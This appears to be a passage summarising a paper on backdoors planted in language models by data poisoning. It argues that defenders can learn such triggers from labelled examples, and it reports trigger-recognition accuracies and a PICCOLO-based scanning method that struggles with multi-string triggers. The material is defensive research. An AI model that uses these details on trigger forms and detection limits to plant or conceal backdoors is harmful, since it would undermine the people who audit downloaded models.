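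*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that trojans planted by ordinary poisoning also can't have the protection of a digital signature. If training can teach a network to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many such examples can use the same training to learn the trigger rule. An attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. The proof covers attacks in which information about the trigger enters only through the labels, and the network sees the same kind of inputs in training and in later use. Cryptographic trojans avoid this limit because the attacker chooses the weights or the random numbers directly.

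Kaneko tested this on four language models using sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the trojaned models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both were close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. The trojaned models reached 86% and the defender's models 84% on the *Hidden Killer* sentence structures, and 79% and 80% on a writing style.

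These defenders started with thousands of labelled examples, but someone scanning a downloaded model usually has no triggered inputs. Kaneko therefore used PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers and labelled each suggestion by the trojaned model's response. This worked as well as the true labels when the trigger required one or two strings. When it required ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO also searches for particular words, so this method still assumes something about the trigger's form.
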